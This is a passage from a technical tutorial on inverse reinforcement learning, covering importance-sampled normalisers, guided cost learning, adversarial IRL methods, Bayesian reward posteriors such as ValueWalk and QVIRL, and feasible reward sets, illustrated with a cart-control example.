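The weights correct the average, but they cannot make up for a lack of draws near the optimum. If a learner draws gains uniformly from 0.1 to 1.9, about 9% land within two standard deviations of the optimum under the density for q = r = 1 and β = 100. With five carts whose gains vary independently, all five gains must land in that range, which happens in about 6 of every million draws. A thousand draws have only a 0.6% chance of including at least one such combination.

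The effective sample size measures this loss. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) defines it through a ratio of variances. Roughly, it is the number of draws from the target distribution itself that would give an equally precise estimate. That quantity is hard to calculate, so most people use an approximation, which *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) gives as

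ESS = (Σⱼ wⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ².

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single sample has all the weight, to the number of samples, when all the weights are equal. For one cart, a thousand uniform draws have an effective sample size of about 80. For five carts, it is usually barely above 1, because the best draw has more weight than all the others combined. The normaliser estimated from those draws is usually less than a millionth of its true value.

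Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the target and the sampler. Divergences add across independent gains, so the sample sizes multiply:

| Separate gains | Draws with every gain within two standard deviations | Effective share of a very large sample | Draws needed, roughly |
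|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8% | 11 |
| 5 | 6 in a million | 3 in a million | 150,000 |
| 10 | 3 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 21 billion |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and an accurate estimate can take many times more samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates bounds showing that an estimate from far fewer samples than the threshold is very likely to be too low. The total comes out too small when the samples miss the good region, and only a rare lucky draw makes it too large.

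Small mismatches between the sampler and the target distribution compound as the dimension grows. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* point out that the error of importance sampling shrinks with the square root of the sample size in any dimension, but the constant multiplying it can grow exponentially with the dimension. If a normal sampler is 20% too wide in each gain, the effective sample size is 95% of the actual sample size with one gain, but only 0.7% with a hundred.

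### Rewards that hide between the samples

Underestimating the normaliser is harmful only because the size of the error depends on the reward. The learner searches for rewards that make the demonstration look likely, and a smaller normaliser makes it look more likely. The learner therefore tends to favour rewards whose best alternatives fall where there are no samples.

Suppose a demonstrator picks gains for five carts with β = 100. The demonstrations' average cost is about 0.025 above the minimum, while the best of a thousand uniform draws is typically about 0.3 above it. Almost every demonstration therefore has a lower cost than every sampled alternative. Doubling all the costs widens the gap and raises the estimated likelihood, and doubling them again does the same. The fitted weights grow without bound, although the true β is 100.

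With more flexible rewards, the error can change which behaviour the learned reward favours. Suppose an obstacle has equally many good paths on each side, and a demonstrator always passes on the left. If the reward includes a bonus of b for passing on the right, the Boltzmann model gives the left side a probability of 1/(1 + eᵇ). This is 50% with no bonus and 0.7% with a bonus of 5, so a few demonstrations would be enough to rule that bonus out. But if all the samples pass on the left, the estimated probability of the left is 100% for any b. An unsampled region adds nothing to the estimated normaliser, so a high reward there doesn't lower the estimated likelihood of the demonstrations.

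The damage depends on the form of the reward. If the reward has only two weights, the behaviour on one side determines the reward on the other, but a neural network can fit the left side well and assign almost any reward to the right. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because the samples on the left can have equal importance weights even when they miss an entire cluster of good behaviour.

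### Retraining the sampler

The best sampler for estimating Z draws each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(r(τ)). Every weight is then equal, so a single sample would give Z exactly. This distribution depends on the reward, so the sampler should change whenever the reward estimate does, as Shkurti points out in *Imitation Learning for Robotics*.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, did this by training a policy on the current cost and using its attempts as samples. Writing c for the cost, they minimise

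(1/N) · Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log[(1/M) · Σⱼ zⱼ · exp(−c(τⱼ))],

where the first sum runs over N demonstrations and the second over M samples. The weight zⱼ is one divided by the average density of τⱼ under all the policies that have supplied samples, so the learner can keep using old attempts. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the new trajectories to the sample set.
2. Draw a batch of demonstrations and a batch of samples, and put the demonstrations in with the samples.
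3. Adjust the cost to reduce the objective, repeating with new batches.
4. Improve the policy under the new cost, without letting it change too far in one step.

Adding the demonstrations to the samples prevents the runaway fit, because their low costs then count towards the normaliser. Finn and colleagues report that without this step the objective often became unbounded on small batches. The density that produced the demonstrations is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution fitted to the demonstrations.

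The policy minimises expected cost minus entropy. Without the entropy term, it would collapse onto the single best trajectory and stop being useful as a sampler. In a test with 40 demonstrations from known distributions, the trajectories learned without the entropy term had the right average but no variation, while those learned without importance weights varied far too much.

The full method came closest to the true distribution, with a KL divergence over 100 time steps of 231 when it used the demonstrations' true density and 273 when it had to estimate that density. The match was still far from exact. The lower figure is 2.3 per step, which in one dimension is the divergence between two equally wide normal distributions whose centres are 2.1 standard deviations apart.

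The robot experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and neural network cost functions. In one task, the robot had to place a plate in a dish rack. Guided cost learning succeeded every time after 90 sampled attempts, while relative entropy IRL never succeeded after 100. In the other, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. Guided cost learning got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, and relative entropy IRL got 10%. In simulation, giving the fixed-sampler methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

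These results are strong evidence for adapting the sampler, but weaker evidence that the method finds the demonstrator's reward. When the researchers trained a new policy from scratch on the learned pouring cost, only 34% of the almonds reached the cup. The learned plate cost did pass this test. Finn and colleagues explain that for complicated motions, the learned costs tend to be valid only near the trajectories that the sampler visited. We would expect this if the cost can take any value elsewhere.

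An adaptive sampler can correct some of these errors. If the fitted cost is too low somewhere near the current policy, the policy moves there, and the learner uses the new samples to raise the cost. This correction only happens if the policy reaches the region. The controllers in guided cost learning follow a normal distribution around one path and change gradually, so they are poorly suited to finding a separate cluster of paths on the far side of an obstacle.

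The training objective doesn't push samplers to cover both sides either. It minimises the KL divergence from the sampler to the target, which heavily penalises samples in bad regions but only mildly penalises omissions. With two equally good clusters, a sampler that matches one perfectly and ignores the other has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. A single wide bell curve spanning both would put many samples in the obstacle and usually have a much higher divergence. Adding the demonstrations to the sample set ensures that it includes any cluster the demonstrator used, but not those the demonstrator rejected.

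### Adversarial methods

Later in 2016, a second paper showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) let the policy be the generator and gave the discriminator the form

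D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

The discriminator takes the policy's density q as given and learns only the cost c and a constant Z. The value of Z that classifies best is provably an importance-sampling estimate of the normaliser, and the gradient for the cost is then the same as in maximum entropy IRL. The generator's loss is the expected cost minus entropy, as before. The classification problem replaces the hard integral with one adjustable constant, whose accuracy still depends on where the samples fall.

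Classifying whole trajectories works badly, because small differences at each step add up. If the policy and the demonstrator differ by a KL divergence of 0.1 per step, trajectories of 100 steps differ by 10, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's estimate calls for about 22,000 of them. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore classified single steps. Their method, AIRL, uses

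D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

In each round, the learner collects trajectories from its policy, trains D to tell the demonstrator's steps from its own, and improves the policy with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), which is the learned reward plus an entropy bonus. The link to maximum entropy IRL is exact only if the policy is fully optimised for the current f. In practice, the learner updates the policy only a few times before f changes again.

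Training ends when the discriminator can do no better than chance. Then D is ½ everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, the trivial fit that Rawat and Rust described. For the soft-optimal cart, whose actions vary around −0.618x with a standard deviation of 0.044, this is

f(x, a) = 2.2 − 258·(a + 0.618x)².

This function has no separate terms for distance and effort, so Fu and colleagues also split f into a reward g and a shaping term, f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s). Whether g matches the true reward depends on further assumptions about the reward and the dynamics.

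On standard simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations, AIRL, the step-by-step version, did much better than the whole-trajectory version. On the four-legged "ant", AIRL scored 1,239, the whole-trajectory version 461, and the demonstrator 1,538. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, scored 1,359. GAIL's discriminator has no special form and outputs ½ everywhere at the end of training, so GAIL yields a policy but no reward. AIRL and GAIL scored similarly, which suggests that learning a reward need not make imitation worse, but these scores do not measure whether the reward is right.

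AIRL has the same limitation as guided cost learning. Its discriminator is trained only on steps that the demonstrator or the policy took, so the training data don't determine f elsewhere. The policy may also settle on one of several good ways to behave, and the discriminator then gets no further information about the ones the policy no longer uses.

### What researchers use now

Adversarial training remains the usual approach in continuous control. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) calls it the predominant paradigm while proposing a more stable, non-adversarial alternative. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body robot control, includes GAIL and Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), and recommends AMP for stylised humanoid movement. AMP combines a hand-written task reward with a discriminator that scores the style of movement.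 *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) replaces the classifier with a measure of distance between distributions, but still uses GAIL and AIRL as baselines.

Recent work has made these methods cheaper to run. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) learns a model of the dynamics, so the policy needs less practice in the real environment. With 64 demonstrations per task, the steps of interaction needed to reach optimal performance were:

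| Simulated robot | Earlier method without a model (OPT-AIL) | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 210,000 | about 60,000 |
| Walker | about 320,000 | about 120,000 |
| Humanoid | about 220,000 | about 90,000 |

The savings concern how fast a policy learns to imitate, and not how well the method recovers a reward.

Training is still difficult. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) notes that the GAN framework tends to be unstable. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, still describes the normaliser as the main computational challenge. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) sums over the demonstration and a set of other observed trajectories, and adjusts the weight of each. This reduces the computation but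 leaves unobserved behaviour out of the sum.

Researchers have also applied these methods to language models, where a trajectory is a piece of text. *rePIRL* (2026) closely follows the logic of guided cost learning. It learns a reward for the steps of a model's reasoning and estimates the normaliser by importance-weighting the current model's own answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to infer such a reward from written expert reasoning.

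Other methods need only final answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model against a critic that compares its answers with an expert's, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) learns a continuous reward from reference answers.

A few samples can be enough to estimate a normaliser when training a language model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains a model towards a target distribution that reweights a base model's answers, which requires a normaliser for each problem. Using 128 precomputed samples per problem gave no clear advantage over 4 samples drawn during training. The base model already produces plausible text, so sampling from it works far better than sampling uniformly. However, the comparison measured the trained model's performance, which may not require an accurate normaliser.

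## Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

Most of the methods so far end with a single reward, even when others fit the behaviour almost as well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives every candidate reward a probability instead. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each reward was before any behaviour was observed. Multiplying it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward, gives the posterior, up to a constant:

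P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) · P(R).

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach for finite problems. Their likelihood is a Boltzmann model built on the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Later papers write it as

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

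with one such factor for each observed action. The soft-optimal policy has the same form, but its action values allow for the demonstrator's later mistakes.

The choice of prior depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, and a normal or Laplacian prior, both peaked at zero, when most states probably have little reward. They also prove that Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, so the programme's penalty on large rewards is equivalent to a prior.

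### A random walk over rewards

The posterior rarely has a formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with a random walk called PolicyWalk. The walk moves over a grid in the space of rewards and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
2. Check whether the current optimal policy is still optimal under the new reward. If it isn't, plan again, starting from the old policy.
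3. Compute the posterior density of the new reward and move there with probability min(1, new density / old density).

In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The unknown constant cancels in the ratio, but the action values remain. They depend on the best behaviour under each reward, so the walk requires repeated planning. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that solving one such planning problem can take hours with neural networks, and the walk may require solving thousands.

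Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior over N states, the walk converges in a number of steps that grows like N². The proof requires every reward to be smaller than a bound proportional to 1/N. This restriction matters, though they call it harmless because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. The likelihood depends on β times the reward, so shrinking the rewards while β stays fixed amounts to assuming a more random demonstrator. Under the proof's conditions, the demonstrations can change the relative density of two rewards by at most a constant factor, so the guarantee doesn't cover the sharply peaked posteriors that come from plentiful data.

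### A posterior for the cart

Planning for the cart takes one formula, so an analyst can evaluate the posterior on a grid without a random walk. Suppose again that the operator picks one gain per run with density proportional to exp(−βJ(k)), with r = 1 and β = 100, and that the analyst sees a single gain of 0.618. The seven ratios in this table start with equal probability:

| Ratio q/r | Density of the observed gain | Posterior probability |
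|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.4% |
| 0.63 | 1.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.79 | 6.2 | 24% |
| 1.00 | 9.9 | 39% |
| 1.26 | 6.1 | 24% |
| 1.58 | 1.1 | 4.3% |
| 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

Each ratio is 26% larger than the one before, so equal weights on this grid approximate a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of q/r. A prior that is uniform in q/r itself gives more weight to large ratios. If the ratio ranges from 0.1 to 10, the uniform prior puts 91% of its probability on ratios above 1, compared with 50% for the logarithmic prior.

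Finer grids over the whole range from 0.1 to 10 give these posteriors:

| β | Prior | Median q/r | Central 95% range | Probability that q/r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | uniform in q/r | 1.04 | 0.63 to 1.58 | 57% |
| 100 | uniform in log(q/r) | 0.99 | 0.59 to 1.52 | 48% |
| 10 | uniform in q/r | 1.44 | 0.29 to 4.0 | 71% |
| 10 | uniform in log(q/r) | 0.86 | 0.14 to 3.1 | 43% |

When the operator is consistent, the two priors lead to nearly the same conclusion. With β = 10, many more gains are plausible under each reward, so one observation gives less information about the reward and the prior has more influence. Under one prior, the analyst would then conclude that the operator probably weights distance more heavily, and under the other, effort.

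The limits of the range can matter too. A logarithmic prior without a lower limit has infinite weight near zero. Because the likelihood approaches a small positive value as q/r approaches zero, this prior would not give a valid posterior.

### Reducing the cost of planning

Choosing more carefully which rewards to try can save computation. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, to the likelihoods computed so far. The model predicts the likelihood of untried rewards and how uncertain each prediction is. The paper's algorithm, BO-IRL, then plans for the reward with the greatest expected improvement in likelihood.

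A standard Gaussian process assumes that rewards with similar parameters have similar likelihoods. This fails in inverse reinforcement learning, because shaping can change the parameters a great deal without changing the behaviour. BO-IRL therefore describes a reward by how strongly it favours each demonstration τ over a fixed set of random trajectories with the same start and length:

exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))].

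Shaping cancels here if the trajectories are long enough. On the cart, the original and shaped costs map to the same point.

In a small gridworld, BO-IRL needed an average of 16 iterations to match the demonstrator's return, compared with 631 for Ramachandran and Amir's method, but it succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 80% for their method. On a road network, it needed 2 iterations and their method needed 98. BO-IRL outputs a map of the likelihood, so an analyst who wants a posterior still has to combine that map with a prior.

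ValueWalk, the method that Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, removes the planning problem by sampling action values instead of rewards. Given a full table of optimal action values, the reward follows directly:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·E[max over b of Q*(s′, b)].

For the cart with q = r = 1, the optimal action value is −(x² + a² + 1.618(x + a)²). The last term is the cost of continuing from the next position, and removing it leaves the reward, −(x² + a²). Computing the action value from the reward requires solving the control problem to find the coefficient 1.618. ValueWalk evaluates the prior at the reward implied by the action value, with a correction for the change of variables. It also uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but plausible moves.

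| Number of states | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.0 s | 4.2 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18 s | 0.77 s |

These times are per effective sample in gridworlds. On control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours. For continuous actions, Bajgar and colleagues approximate the integral in the likelihood with a set of sampled actions. They say this works for actions with few dimensions and leave actions with more dimensions to future work.

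Variational inference is much faster. It starts with a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters to approximate the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar used it in AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single estimate of each action's value. A penalty with weight λ keeps the two consistent. AVRIL needs only recorded data, which suits medicine, where a half-trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients. On intensive-care records, it matched 89.1% of held-out decisions about ventilators, compared with 87.3% for a model trained only to copy the doctors' actions.

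AVRIL converged in one to five minutes on the tasks that took ValueWalk hours. But its reward distribution depends on a single estimate of the action values, as if the optimal policy were known, so its posterior is much too narrow.

Preference labels can also make posterior sampling faster. *Bayesian REX*, the method in *Safe Imitation Learning Via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference From Preferences* (2020), can draw 100,000 posterior samples in five minutes on a laptop, but someone has to say which demonstrations are better.

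### Q-based Variational IRL

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's focus on action values. Its method, QVIRL, represents uncertainty about the action values. For continuous states, a neural network gives each state–action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. Pairs that are close in this space have strongly correlated values, so the result is a Gaussian process over Q*.

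QVIRL then has to approximate three quantities. The first is the maximum in the equation for the reward, because the larger of two normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which replaces the maximum of two normal variables with a normal variable of the same mean and variance. Repeating this for each further action gives an approximately normal value for the next state, and so a normal distribution for the reward. In continuous environments, QVIRL usually estimates the average over next states from the observed one alone, which is exact if the dynamics are deterministic.

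Next is the likelihood, averaged over the uncertain action values. QVIRL approximates it by

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v_ab/π²)),

where μ_a is the mean value of action a and v_ab is the variance of the difference between the values of a and b. Greater uncertainty moves the predicted probabilities closer together. Standard variational inference averages the logarithm of the likelihood, whereas QVIRL takes the logarithm of this average. Its objective is therefore not the standard one, and the case for its accuracy rests on tests.

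QVIRL has to measure how far the reward distribution is from the prior. It can't do this at every point of a continuous space, so it uses batches of demonstrated steps and, where available, other steps from the same environment. Using only these points requires a weight to balance the prior against the likelihood, a balance that Bayes' theorem would otherwise determine. In two of the continuous tasks, training also adjusted the scale and smoothness of the prior, so the prior was not fully independent of the data.

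The most informative test used 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each. ValueWalk's samples served as the reference posterior.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's missed it almost half the time.

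The other baselines were behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly, and IQ-Learn, which learns one set of action values. On a simulated lunar lander and a highway simulator, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the baselines, which caught up with more data. Learning from raw pixels on the video game Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 against IQ-Learn's 20.0. On Space Invaders, it scored 701 (standard error 42) against IQ-Learn's 740 (standard error 31).

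All of these tasks had a short list of possible actions. QVIRL handles continuous states, but both Clark's method and the sum in the likelihood go through the actions one at a time. The tests did not cover near-ties like the one between actions −0.618 and −0.617 on the cart. The larger tasks show that QVIRL imitates well at scale, but they had no reference posterior, so the evidence for its calibration comes from gridworlds.

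### Acting on a posterior

A learner with a posterior over rewards still has to pick one policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest average return across the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward, because the return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. For the cart with β = 10 and a prior uniform in q/r, the posterior mean of the ratio is 1.62, so the gain with the highest average return is 0.70.

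A cautious learner may give more weight to the rewards under which it would do badly. One way to measure this risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at the 10% level is the average return over the worst tenth of cases. Chan and van der Schaar cite 2020 work by Brown, Niekum and Petrik that optimises CVaR over a distribution of rewards. A 2021 successor, PG-BROIL, balances CVaR against the average return. It extends the idea to continuous problems by using policy gradients, which improve a policy in small steps.

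For the cart, the tenth of the posterior with the highest cost has an average ratio of about 3.6, and the best gain for those cases is 0.82. Using 0.82 instead of 0.70 lowers the cost in the worst tenth by 1.8% and raises the average cost by 2.0%. Hedging makes little difference here because the cost curves are flat near their minimum.

Whether hedging raises or lowers the gain depends on a choice of units. With the effort weight fixed at 1, the largest losses occur under rewards with a large distance weight, so hedging raises the gain. If the analyst fixed the distance weight instead, the largest losses would occur under rewards with a large effort weight, and hedging would lower the gain. An analyst can avoid this dependence by measuring the percentage by which each policy falls short of the best one under the same reward.

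The gridworld results for hedging are also modest. Bajgar and colleagues report that optimising CVaR improved the worst cases for every method. QVIRL's worst cases improved from 49.0 to 49.7, with standard errors of about 3, while its return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. ValueWalk's worst cases improved from 59.9 to 62.1. The truly optimal policy scored only −4.1 on this measure because it crosses squares that the demonstrations give no information about.

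### Choosing the next demonstration

The learner can also use the posterior to choose the most useful demonstration to request. One rule is to request a demonstration from the starting state with the largest expected information gain, or reduction in uncertainty about the reward. Another aims to reduce the risk of high regret.

In the cart example, if the operator starts at x = 2 instead of x = 1, every cost is four times as large. With β fixed, this has the same effect as raising β from 100 to 400, so the operator's gains vary half as much. One run from x = 2 therefore gives about as much information as four runs from x = 1. Under the percentage tolerance in the first section, the starting point made no difference. The advantage comes entirely from the assumption that people choose more precisely when more is at stake.

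In the gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues let each method request up to 30 short demonstrations, chosen by expected information gain. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. On the lunar lander, QVIRL did substantially better with either rule for choosing demonstrations than with random requests.

### What more data can settle

Further runs reduce some of the cart's uncertainty. If the operator's true ratio is 1 and β really is 100, then after 100 runs the 95% range narrows to about 0.95 to 1.05 under either prior.

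Other uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose the analyst also allows a shaping term, so that the cost is q·x² + r·a² + c·(a² + 2xa). As with the earlier shaped costs, the likelihood doesn't depend on c. If the prior for c is a normal distribution centred on zero and independent of the other weights, the posterior for c is identical to the prior, however many runs the analyst observes. More runs also don't reduce uncertainty about the split between β and the overall size of the reward.

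A posterior mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and its width alone doesn't distinguish them. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds, the demonstrator headed for a square that ended the episode. The true reward there was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values, because ending the episode is still attractive if every other square is worse. Lowering the final reward by c, and every other reward by (1 − γ)c, leaves the differences between action values unchanged. No number of demonstrations in that gridworld can distinguish the resulting reward functions, so only the prior makes one more plausible than another.

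More data overwhelm the prior for q/r but not for c, so collecting data only partly answers the objection that Bayesian results depend on the prior. For c, an analyst can use a prior that reflects real knowledge or report how the conclusions change under several priors. This dependence on the prior for c is harmless if the learner only has to control the same cart.

### Overconfidence and missed rewards

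A posterior can be narrow and wrong if the model of how the operator chooses actions is wrong. The operator in the earlier example has a true ratio of 1.58, but a badly tuned controller always gives a gain of 0.618. After ten runs, the analyst's 95% range with β = 100 is about 0.87 to 1.16, which excludes the true ratio.

A common response is to assume a less consistent demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues tested this by training QVIRL with the wrong β in gridworlds, and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's consistency did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, underestimating it gave the best results. But they measured the probability that the learner gave to the best action, which doesn't show whether the reward intervals were reliable. The simulated demonstrators also made independent errors, unlike the badly tuned controller.

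They suggest inferring β along with the reward in future work. For the badly tuned controller, this would make matters worse, because ten identical gains look like the work of an extremely consistent operator. Allowing for a persistent error in each operator's controller would widen the range. But it would be impossible to tell the error from the preference using the runs alone, so separating them would depend on the prior.

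The posterior may also have several separate peaks, and an algorithm can miss some of them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that Ramachandran and Amir's method gave high probability to rewards near the true one but missed other regions that explained the demonstrations equally well. A single normal distribution, as in AVRIL and QVIRL, can't represent separate peaks.

Samplers can escape a minor peak if they run long enough, but it is hard to know how long that is. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) pooled demonstrations from two simulated people with different rewards. After 300 sweeps, their sampler had settled on three groups under several settings, but after 500 it had found the correct two and sorted every demonstration correctly. Comparing independent runs is a standard check, but it fails if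 they all get stuck on the same peak.

Finding every peak doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. In a simulated reaching task, BO-IRL's later iterations found rewards that explained the demonstrations better but produced worse policies. One of them rewarded the robot for being anywhere in a large region around the target, so moving the gripper to the target earned no extra reward. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest examining the alternative rewards afterwards and choosing one, which uses knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain.

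## Computing the whole set of compatible rewards

A Bayesian analyst needs a prior to choose between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. Without a prior, an analyst can compute the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, and choose later. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) studied this whole set in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* instead of looking for one reward in it.

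Finding a single reward is an ill-posed problem because two learners with the same perfect data can return different rewards and both be correct. Measuring a learner's error then requires an added rule for choosing among those rewards. The set of all compatible rewards depends only on the demonstrator's policy and the dynamics. A learner that knows both can compute the set exactly, and one that estimates them gets an approximate set with a measurable error. The usual measure is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

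A 2023 paper by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli gave the first lower bounds on the amount of data needed to estimate the set of compatible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) extended the bound to discounted problems. With S states, A actions and a target accuracy of ε, the number of samples grows roughly as S²A/ε². A continuous space has infinitely many states, so it needs a different approach.

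### A linear-programming test for membership

Linear programming gives a test of whether a reward belongs to the set. It is easiest to state for costs. Take a cost c and any function u of the state, and define the excess cost

e(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ·E[u(x′)] − u(x).

Summing the discounted excess along a run cancels every u except the one at the starting state, as with potential shaping. A policy's total excess is therefore its total cost minus u at the starting state. If the excess is never negative, no policy can cost less than u at the starting state.

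Finding the highest such lower bound is a linear programme. Its dual minimises cost over occupancy measures and has the same optimal value. The demonstrator is therefore optimal exactly when some u makes the excess non-negative everywhere and zero in total along the demonstrator's runs.

For the cart with q = r = 1, the function u(x) = 1.618x² passes this test. The excess is

x² + a² + 1.618(x + a)² − 1.618x² = 2.618(a + 0.618x)²,

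which is zero when the operator takes the action −0.618x and positive for every other action.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* that the test works when states and actions are both continuous. They assume that both are bounded and that costs and dynamics vary smoothly. The demonstrator's policy can be random or depend on the past, because the test uses only its occupancy measure. The test reduces to Ng and Russell's inequalities when there are finitely many states, the demonstrator always takes the same action, and the reward depends only on the state.

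Rearranging the definition of the excess gives a recipe for every member of the set:

c(x, a) = u(x) − γ·E[u(x′)] + e(x, a).

Any u will do, along with any e that is non-negative everywhere and zero for the demonstrator's actions. Metelli and colleagues derived this formula for finite problems. The terms in u are a shaping of the zero cost, and e is a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's behaviour. Among quadratic costs for the cart, the recipe gives

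α·(x² + a²) + c·(a² + 2xa), with α ≥ 0 and any c.

These costs form a half-plane in the three-dimensional space of quadratic costs. Requiring the xa term to be zero leaves only the costs with q = r, as in the first section.

Requiring the operator's actions to be exactly optimal makes the set of compatible costs sensitive to small variations in behavior. If the actions vary slightly around −0.618x, every one of them must be optimal, so the excess must be zero over a whole range of actions. A quadratic excess can do this only if it is zero everywhere. The only compatible costs are then shaped versions of the zero cost, which would make the operator appear indifferent between all actions.

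### Allowing for a near-optimal demonstrator

Kamoutsi and colleagues relax the test with a tolerance ε. A cost is in their ε-feasible set if some u satisfies

(the demonstrator's total discounted excess) ≤ ε, and

e(x, a) ≥ −ε for every state x and action a.

They prove that such a u exists exactly when the demonstrator's regret is at most

ε·(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this is 101ε.

The proof in one direction sums the inequalities. If no step has an excess below −ε, the best policy's total excess is at least −ε/(1 − γ), because the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). The demonstrator's total excess is at most ε, so the difference between their costs is at most ε + ε/(1 − γ), which equals the bound. The proof in the other direction raises the optimal cost from each state by the constant ε/(1 − γ). This lowers every excess by ε and brings the demonstrator's total excess down to ε.

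The factor of 101 matters when reading a program's output, because an ε of 0.1 allows a regret of 10.1 over the whole run. A run at γ = 0.99 has a discounted length of 100 steps, so this is about 0.1 per step.

The cart's range of ratios from 0.67 to 1.58 is a set of this kind, with the tolerance expressed as a percentage of the total cost. An analyst can find the range of any weight by minimising and then maximising it under the constraints that define the set. Unlike a posterior based on the Boltzmann model, this range doesn't narrow when an operator keeps repeating the same error, so the badly tuned operator's true ratio of 1.58 stays just inside it.

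### Normalisation removes constants but not shaping

The zero cost passes both versions of the test, as does every other constant cost. Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude them by requiring the excess to integrate to one over all states and actions:

∫ e(x, a) dx da = 1.

If the cost is a constant C, the optimal total from every state is C/(1 − γ). Using this as u gives an excess of C + γC/(1 − γ) − C/(1 − γ) = 0 everywhere, so the integral is zero instead of one.

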